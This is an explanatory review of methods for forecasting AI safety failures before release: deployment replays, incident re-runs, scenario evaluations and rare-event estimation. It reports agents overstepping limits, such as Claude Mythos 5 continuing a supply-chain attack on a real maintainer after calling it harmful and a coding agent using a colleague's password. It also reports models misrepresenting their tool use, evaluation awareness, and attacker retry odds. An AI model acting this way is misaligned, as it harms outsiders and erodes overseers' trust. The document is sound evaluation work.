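In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that draws records at random, which it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from de-identified ChatGPT conversations with a model Y that is already in use. They pick user messages at random and keep each conversation up to and including that message. A candidate model X, which the company hasn't released yet, then writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for a fixed list of failures. With N replies, the forecast for failure c is:

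r_c(X → Y) = (number of replies in which X shows c) / N

After the release, they run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The main study covered GPT-5.4 Thinking and 20 kinds of failure, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Those outcomes came from about 700,000 conversations.

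Deployment Simulation was compared with "challenging prompts", an existing set of evaluations built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

These percentages are 12 and 7 cases out of 13, pooled over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the scores were four out of four and two out of four. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No earlier model had failed those prompts, and neither did GPT-5.4, so the prompts predicted no change each time. Without the extremism cases, Deployment Simulation got 9 out of 10 right and the challenging prompts got 7. A developer can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5.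 Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation got 20 right and the challenging prompts got 16.

The forecasts of actual rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 worked about equally well. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 failures but slightly worse on average, so the study did not support its main hypothesis.

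The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates had to come mainly from the replay software. They then isolated the effect of starting from another model's history by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for reusing old transcripts, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are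 closely related, and the result may not carry over to models from different companies.

### Test awareness and simulated tools

Replayed conversations rarely look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to label complete transcripts as real use or evaluation. The copies labelled 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations and 5.12% of replayed ones, compared with 98.9–100% for six groups of conventional evaluations. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming.

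The comparison shows that the replay leaves few traces. But because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies (prefill awareness).

Agents are harder to replay because their next step can depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the result of each tool call. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with Codex, the company's coding agent.

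The simulated tools were easy to spot when the simulator had no extra resources. A judge built on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated continuations side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But they had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a stronger model might still see a difference.

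OpenAI has kept using the method. The contents of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 list separate forecasts from ChatGPT traffic and from internal traffic.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Evaluators outside OpenAI can't sample its logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in production.

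The forecasts were rough but informative, with 95% within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. On the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate found in real use, so old conversations can expose a failure that the models in them never showed.

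WildChat is much less useful for predicting the behavior of agents. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecast errors for the six failures most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times larger than for the other failures. An outside evaluator can use WildChat for a first estimate of a chatbot's behavior, but has little reason to trust it for a coding agent.

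Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. They compared the ranking with published results from Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This might mean that natural and invented states reveal the same differences in safety. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings could instead reflect common faults, such as poor instruction-following, in which case the agreement reveals little about rare and serious ones. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, though replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

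### What ordinary traffic misses

Few users in a random sample of conversations are trying hard to break the model, and those few wrote their messages in response to the old model. In a replay, they can't change tactics when the new model refuses. Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply, so it also can't test whether a persistent attacker could get the new model to comply over many turns. The GPT-5 studies left out API traffic, business accounts and conversations with attached files, where some kinds of misuse may be more common.

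If a new model can work unsupervised for a day, people will give it jobs that nobody gave its predecessor, and the old logs will contain no states from the middle of those jobs. New tools and product changes also create states that the old logs lack. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming for those.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show that the choice of starting states can change which model looks safer. In an OpenAI simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a UK AISI evaluation modelled on a real incident, Astra attempted a full attack on outsiders in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for Sol. Both results can be correct, because Astra may behave better on ordinary coding tasks and worse when it is stuck on a hacking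 exercise. A random sample of coding tasks would contain few states in which the model is stuck on a hacking exercise.

### The incident of July 2026

The incident happened during UK AISI's own cyber evaluations. Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during a hacking exercise, which means it tried to plant malicious code in software that others rely on. It targeted the maintainer of an open-source project, a real person with no connection to the exercise. The Record quotes the institute as saying its evaluation design had enabled the incident "to some degree".

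Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know why the model had done this and what would have stopped it. They resumed the run from a compaction summary, the summary of earlier work that replaces a long transcript when an agent's context fills up. They produced this summary by applying the original evaluation's compaction process to the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit its malicious change.

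A compaction summary is a natural place to intervene because agent software ordinarily replaces earlier conversation history with one. After compaction, a working agent has only its instructions, the summary and whatever follows. Its earlier reasoning and tool results are usually gone, so their absence isn't suspicious. The evaluator can change a fact in the summary instead of rewriting hundreds of messages that might contradict it, and can test the late stages of a long task without running the early ones.

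The wording of a summary can also affect what the model does next. The software's summary for Mythos 5 called real people "personas" and contained the word "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this language with neutral terms in every run, so their starting state differed slightly from the original, and the experiment doesn't show how much the misleading words contributed to the incident.

They then added up to 16 edits, chosen at random and checked for consistency. These included statements that the maintainer was a real person, that the exercise didn't cover this person, and that the apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence. They ran each model 25 times at each even number of edits from 0 to 16, or 225 runs per model. In each run, the model continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. They also gave the models the same summaries and asked directly whether the attack was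 in scope and would harm a real person.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack and to undo what it had done. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

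The instruction was part of a summary that still listed the attack among the possible next steps. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a person would normally set such limits in the system prompt or a user message. The 12% rate therefore applies to a model given a contradictory summary, and the model might obey a direct order from its user more reliably. The 25 out of 25 result is harder to dismiss, because the model could state the relevant facts when asked but didn't act on them.

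Other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also continued the attack after stating that it would harm a real person. The size of this gap depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test.

Anthropic has used the same approach on separate incidents in its own cyber evaluations. In one, an unreleased research model detected that it was on the real internet and stopped its attack. When Anthropic re-ran it from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs, so the good outcome may have been luck.

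### One hundred scenarios that start from failure

UK AISI also tested whether the behaviour went beyond a single incident, as Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, with guidance on which situations were likely to elicit the behaviour. Each scenario gave the tested model a hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, and most began with an invented compaction summary of attempts that had all failed. In the typical severe runs they describe, the suggested next steps did not mention a supply-chain attack. Opus 5 usually simulated everything the tested model interacted with, using a version of Petri, for up to 200 turns. It could rewind a run when the tested model noticed a mistake in the simulation.

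The table gives the results from Järviniemi and colleagues, who ran eight models without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
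| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack in a scenario with fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of context before the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs.

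The third column measures simulation awareness, a model's recognition that its surroundings are simulated. This awareness can inflate the measured harm rate, since a model may be more willing to attack a target it thinks is fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether Astra would attack as often on the real internet, and they left Astra out of their main analysis of the incident. Awareness of being in an alignment test usually lowers the rate instead, so they also can't say how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to the newer Claude models reflects better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often.

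Evaluators can't solve this by discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated, though the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in internal traffic, which was also real use. A model's remark that nothing is real is therefore weak evidence that it would stop if it knew the situation was real.

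The rates also depend on small details of the set-up. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often acted out of scope and added one sentence to the instructions stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its user for permission in 82% of runs and always received the same automated reply to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The reply is standard in software for testing agents, so it is realistic for an agent that works alone. The test probably overstates the risk for an agent whose user reads its questions.

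### What is still artificial

A recorded history is on-policy only for the model that produced it. When Opus 5.5 resumes the incident, it starts partway through an attack that it might never have begun, so the replay tests only whether it recovers. Even Mythos 5's own summary was partly off-policy after the edits. In the 100 scenarios, another model wrote the summaries for all the models, which makes the comparison fairer, though some may still be better than others at detecting that the earlier work wasn't theirs.

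Simulated tools are more convincing when the simulator has a record to copy. In the incident replay, the simulator could draw on what the real tools had returned, and models questioned their tool results less often than in the 100 invented scenarios. The replays were also shorter, which gave the simulator fewer chances to make mistakes. The simulator has to invent more as an agent moves away from the recorded path. Harmful runs may be especially hard to simulate because a model that does something unexpected soon departs from the record.

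Harm rates measured from incidents are also distorted because investigators pick transcripts that ended badly, and the point where they cut a transcript can largely determine the rate. Suppose an agent has to make five harmful decisions in a row to complete an attack, with a 30% chance of making each one. It will complete the attack in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of runs from the start of the task, but in 30% of runs from just before the last decision. Järviniemi and colleagues cut the transcript after Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and begun to act against it, so the 25 out of 25 can't be a rate for hacking exercises in general.

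An evaluator can reduce this problem by resuming the same run from several earlier points. If the harm rate is already high near the start, the task itself is dangerous for that model. If the rate jumps after a particular step, the evaluator should look for that step in other logs, including logs of runs that ended well.

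## Estimating how often the starting state would arise

An evaluator who has found the step after which an agent usually causes harm still needs to know how often agents reach that step. Multiplying the probability of reaching it by the probability of harm once there gives the rate at which agents cause harm this way in real use. The simplest way to estimate the first probability is to count how often agents reach the step in a random sample of real use.

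### When the count is zero

Suppose an evaluator checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations for the state and finds none. The true rate could be zero, or just low enough for the sample to have missed it. If the rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

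n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 100,000 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll give the same figure for their WildChat sample. Williams and colleagues used that rate as a detection threshold when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour.

If 40% of runs from the state end in harm, the state adds at most 0.003% × 0.4 = 0.0012%, or 12 harmful conversations per million. A service with ten million conversations a day could see up to 120 of these a day. The evaluator would need 12 million clean conversations to lower that bound to one a day.

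The bound depends on the quality of the sample and the detector. If a classifier misses half of all cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 100,000 samples are messages from 1,000 long conversations, and the state tends to appear throughout a conversation or not at all, the bound is closer to 3/1,000.

To get a best estimate of the rate, Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count, using (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N samples. Zero cases in 100,000 samples then give a rate of about 0.0005%. This keeps the ratio between a forecast and an outcome finite, but the estimate is only a sixth of the upper bound, so evaluators shouldn't present it as the worst case.

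### Oversampling the rare cases and correcting for it

When the rare part of a starting state is text in the model's own turn, an evaluator with the weights doesn't have to wait for it. They can sample from a convenient distribution q, in which the rare text is common, and weight each run by p/q, where p is the model's own probability of writing that text. This is importance sampling:

P(harm) = average over samples x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

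Here h(x) is 1 if the run ends in harm and 0 otherwise. The table gives invented figures for a model with three kinds of opening and two choices of q. After the opening, the model continues as usual, so only the opening affects the weight.

| Opening | Model's own p | Harm rate after it | Balanced q | Weight | Lopsided q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9978 | 0% | 0.2 | 4.99 | 0.099 | 10.1 |
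| Plain agreement | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 0.9 | 0.00022 |
| Agreement with a warning | 0.002 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2 |

The true harm rate is 0.0002 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0011. In 200 ordinary runs, there is an 80% chance of seeing no harm. With the balanced q, 200 runs would typically include 40 harmful ones after each kind of agreement. Weighting these by 0.0005 and 0.005 gives an estimate of (40 × 0.0005 + 40 × 0.005)/200 = 0.0011, which matches the true rate.

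The lopsided q almost always produces plain agreement, but most of the real risk comes from agreement with a warning. In about 90% of experiments with 200 runs, no harmful run begins with a warning, and the estimate is about 0.0001, or 11 times too low. In most of the others, one such run adds 2/200 = 0.01, which makes the estimate about nine times too high. The average over many experiments would be right, but an evaluator usually runs only one. The low estimates also look precise because their harmful runs all have similar weights.

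Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a model steered against refusal as q. They sample replies from it and compute how likely the unsteered model was to write each one. Importance sampling requires q to give some probability to everything the unsteered model could write. To ensure this and keep the weights from getting too large, they mix the two models' next-token probabilities or switch to the unsteered model after the first few tokens. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but makes them less typical of the unsteered model, so they tune the strength on a tenth of the requests.

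They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five models. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. However, the comparison excluded requests for which the ordinary samples contained nothing harmful, so it can't confirm their smallest estimates, such as a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4.

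These estimates cover only the model's side of the conversation, not how often users send a given request. The exact wording of a request can also matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated harm rate from about 1 in a million to 19%. An evaluator who treats many wordings as one class of starting states therefore needs to sample several of them.

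### Predicting the worst of many queries

A deployed model receives far more queries than anyone can test, and the worst of them may be much worse than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question, and convert each probability p to a score:

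ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small observations, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries. On the line, each tenfold increase in queries divides the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. In that case, the worst query in a test of 1,000 would work once in 10,000 attempts, but the worst in a deployment of 100,000 would be expected to work one time in ten.

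The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 model-written queries for each. To save computation, it mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. But 72% of the main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very poor ones must account for much of its average error. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

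In a smaller test, they sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But with a few hundred samples per query, they could measure only fairly large probabilities, which left less room for error.

They also tested the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set has raised that probability above 50%. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

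The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates, using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable. But if the researchers split the wordings at random, nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups, so the experiment would mainly have tested the forecasts on new wordings rather than new topics.

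### Probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, studies low probability estimation, which means estimating probabilities so small that ordinary sampling would almost never produce a case. Wu and Hilton drew random inputs from a specified distribution and estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, while the true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running about 4 billion inputs through each of three tiny models, which had one, two and four layers.

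Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. For importance sampling, they searched for inputs that produced the token. For activation extrapolation, they split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, treating the parts as independent. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, which can include combinations too rare to appear in the original sample. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

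Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same three models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The input searches often found no example of the rarest tokens and so gave estimates of zero, while activation extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's method moves through activation space in stages, each bringing the activations closer to producing the token. Its estimates were less biased, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, activation extrapolation can still be the better choice.

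Breaking a rare event into less rare stages also works on prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often a model's reply runs to at least 20,000 tokens. They sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 1,000 random prompts, kept the 10% with the longest replies, and generated new prompts near those. After three such steps, about a third of the prompts passed the threshold, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335. This took 3,700 prompts, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would have produced about one such reply.

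A random procedure picked the 40 tokens in each prompt from a small model's vocabulary, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. The estimates depended heavily on the procedure. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, changing which model supplied the vocabulary reduced the estimated probability from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading their figures as rates in deployment. Each probability holds only for the prompt distribution used to estimate it, so a fixed artificial distribution is better for comparing models than for predicting real use.

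The Alignment Research Center has also continued its work on estimation without samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested the center's layer-by-layer approach on simple networks with random weights. The advantage over sampling grew as events became rarer, but nobody can yet apply the result to a chatbot. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as in its infancy.

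### States that no prompt produces

Theorems from Mishra and colleagues imply that an exact steered state almost surely has a reach probability of zero, so the evaluator needs to estimate the frequency of something broader than that exact state.

One option is to estimate how often the behaviour itself would occur without steering. The method from Angell and colleagues uses the steered model to find harmful replies, then weights each one by the unsteered model's probability of writing it divided by the steered model's. This works because the unsteered model could still write the same words. If the steered model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a certain harmful reply and the unsteered model a 1 in a billion chance, the reply would count as one millionth of a harmful run.

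Reweighting works when the edit is only a way to find bad replies to a known prompt. If the edit is supposed to represent a situation, such as an agent believing it has found a leaked password, the evaluator needs to know how often that situation occurs. The evaluator can't estimate that by reweighting replies to a prompt with no password in it.

To estimate how often a steered state would arise, the evaluator can define a neighbourhood around it, record activations at the edited layer in n real conversations, and count how many come within a chosen distance. If none do, the 3/n bound applies to the neighbourhood's frequency. The evaluator also has to show that natural states in the neighbourhood lead to similar behaviour. If the steered state leads to harm in 40% of runs and its natural neighbours do so in 1%, the neighbourhood is too broad, and multiplying the neighbourhood's frequency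 by 40% would greatly overstate the risk.

If a small neighbourhood contains no recorded activations, an evaluator could adapt the staged method from Parulekar and Liu, using closeness to the steered state to define the stages. But that method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, so its estimate depends on the fit. Take the earlier example of natural states in two clusters around −10 and +10, each with a variance of 1. A single bell curve fitted to both would put about 8% of states between −1 and 1, when the true share is about 1 in 10¹⁹. A poor fit can also make the estimate too low. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

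The most direct approach is to search for a text input that has the same effect as the edit. If the evaluator finds one, they can test it without steering and look for similar inputs in real logs. Finding such an input shows that a prompt can produce the behaviour, but not how often users would do so. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find cases too rare to come up in practice.

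A failed search shows very little about how often a state would arise. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but every input gives some hash, and we can easily estimate the probability of any particular one by treating the output as random. The searches that returned zero in Parulekar and Liu's tests simply missed tokens that did occur in the 4 billion random inputs.

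The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a failed search. It assumes n independent samples from the distribution of interest, but a search algorithm chooses each input based on earlier ones and may spend its whole budget in one unpromising region. Ten thousand failed attempts by an optimiser therefore don't show that the rate is below 0.03%. The evaluator can reasonably report which algorithm failed, on what kind of input and with what budget. Running the same algorithm on a behaviour known to have a text trigger also helps, because a search that misses the known trigger provides almost no evidence about whether an unknown one exists.

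### Chance and choice

All these estimates treat the starting state as something that happens by chance. An attacker can choose it, and can keep trying until it occurs. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.0001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts, or 30,000, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n bound. A script can send that many requests, so a low natural rate doesn't show that the risk of misuse is low.

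Angell and colleagues measured the effect by sampling 10,000 replies to each of their 313 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply. They generated the single reply by always taking the model's most likely next token.

| Model | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
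| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Mistakes by the automated judge could explain part of the increase. Even if the model never misbehaved, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000 would, on average, flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests that the judge was usually more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. Someone still needs to read the flagged replies when a result depends on one reply in 10,000.

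The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Jones and colleagues use a version for attempts with different probabilities:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

When p is an average over wordings, an attacker's chance of success also depends on how they choose wordings. Suppose 1 wording in 100 works 1% of the time and the other 99 never work, so p is 0.0001. An attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 10,000 times has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who picks a new wording at random for each of the 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance. An attacker who already knows the good wording needs only about 100 attempts to have the same chance. Evaluators should therefore report how success rates vary between wordings as well as the average.

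Attackers can use these odds only if they can recognise a correct answer among thousands of refusals and wrong ones, which is easy for an abusive message but much harder for a laboratory procedure. The provider may also stop them first. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the account banned, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban. Opening 20 accounts would raise that to about 85%, and someone running an open-weight model on their own computer can't be banned.

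## Reporting and justifying the choice

A red-teaming report usually gives a harm rate and perhaps a few transcripts. To judge whether the starting state was a fair choice, readers also need to know which of the five claims the evaluator is making, how the evaluator chose that state, and what happened when the model started from other states.

The table lists what a report should contain, with entries from an invented evaluation. In this example, a company already runs a coding agent and wants to know how often the agent will misuse other people's passwords in ordinary work. In each test task, the agent's own login has failed and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. The evaluator inserts a passage into the agent's turn in which the agent claims, without evidence, that the colleague has given permission. A run counts as harmful if the agent then uses the password.

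| What to report | Entry in the invented evaluation |
|---|---|
| Claim | The misuse will arise unprompted in deployment |
| Access assumed | Users send text and can't write in the agent's turn; the evaluator can |
| How the evaluator made the state | A 40-token passage inserted into the agent's turn, in 20 tasks with 10 runs each |
| How the evaluator selected it | The most harmful of five passages in trials on other tasks |
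| Distance from natural states | One token had a probability of 0.0003; the other 39 were all above 0.1 |
| Harm rate | 60 of 200 runs (30%, 95% interval about 24 to 37%) |
| Control | A neutral passage of equal length: 8 of 200 runs (4%) |
| Whether the model noticed | It flagged inserted text in 40 of the 200 test runs and in 2 of 200 untampered runs |
| Reach probability | No case in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations |
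| A more natural start | Real sessions with the same failed login and password but no inserted text: 6 of 200 runs (3%) |

For a steered state, the evaluator would also report the layers, the token positions and the results at every steering strength, and use control vectors instead of the neutral passage.

### From 30% to 1 in 100,000

The neutral passage shows that the mere presence of inserted text doesn't explain most of the harm. The two rates differ by 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 33.

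The interval of 24 to 37% assumes that the 200 runs are independent. If all ten runs of a task always ended the same way, the evaluator would have only 20 independent results, and the interval would be about 15 to 52%. The report therefore needs to include the number of tasks as well as the number of runs.

Recognition may have lowered the rate a little. Suppose the agent used the password in 4 of the 40 runs it flagged (10%) and 56 of the 160 it did not flag (35%). If recognition caused the difference, the rate in real cases would be closer to 35%.

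Finding no cases in 100,000 conversations gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100,000 for the reach probability. Multiplying this by the harm rate gives:

0.00003 × 0.30 = 0.000009

That is 0.9 harmful conversations per 100,000. Using the top of the interval, 37%, gives 1.1, so harm through this state affects at most roughly 1 in 100,000 conversations. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that could still be about 100 cases a day. More test runs would barely change the bound, because most of the uncertainty is in the reach probability.

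The data support this sentence: "In conversations like those we sampled, the agent falsely claims permission and then misuses a password at most about once in 100,000 conversations, provided our search missed few cases and the agent acts on its own claims as it did on the one we inserted."

These results don't support the claim "The agent misuses passwords in 30% of conversations", which leaves out the probability of reaching the starting state. Nor do they support "The agent misuses passwords in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations", because the agent sometimes used the password without first claiming permission, and the bound doesn't cover those cases. If 1 in 500 conversations included a failed login and a colleague's password, a 3% harm rate in those conversations would add 6 cases per 100,000, several times more than come from the state the evaluator set out to study.

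It helps to write out both the conclusions a study supports and those it doesn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has a table that lists what a researcher can and can't conclude from each kind of validity, and how to word the claim.

### Reporting a more natural start

The last row of the table resembles a real experiment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used 100 public recordings of people working with Claude Code. A language model chose a natural point to cut each recording. Another model then played the user and wrote the tool results for up to three exchanges, steering the session towards a chosen situation. Judges scored only what the tested model did after the cut.

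In one situation, the agent's own credential failed and a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions.

Lim and Neo also measured how realistic these sessions looked. A judge compared each one with a different real session and picked whichever seemed more real. It picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, the recordings they came from 43%, and scenarios a model had invented from scratch 29%. The last two rates make the 42% much easier to interpret. But the comparison used only ten recordings, and the judge read the real opening along with each continuation, so some of the similarity to the recordings was built in.

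The tested models were Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, so they almost certainly hadn't written the earlier turns. A scan for remarks about being tested found five uncertain cases in 900 runs, compared with one in 100 untouched recordings. This is reassuring about evaluation awareness but doesn't show whether the models noticed that the earlier work wasn't theirs. The method also gives no reach probability, because the steering model tries to create the situation in every run.

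Human ratings are another way to report realism. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 people rated test scenarios, with five ratings per scenario and an average of 4.10 out of 5. Such ratings can expose a clumsy scenario, but they don't show whether the tested model treats the scenario as real or how often similar situations occur.

### What existing guidance asks for

Research papers already recommend reporting some items on the list. Mishra and colleagues recommend separate figures for steering and prompting, and Wang and colleagues recommend separate figures for detection and resistance. An evaluator could follow both recommendations and still not tell readers how often the state arises.

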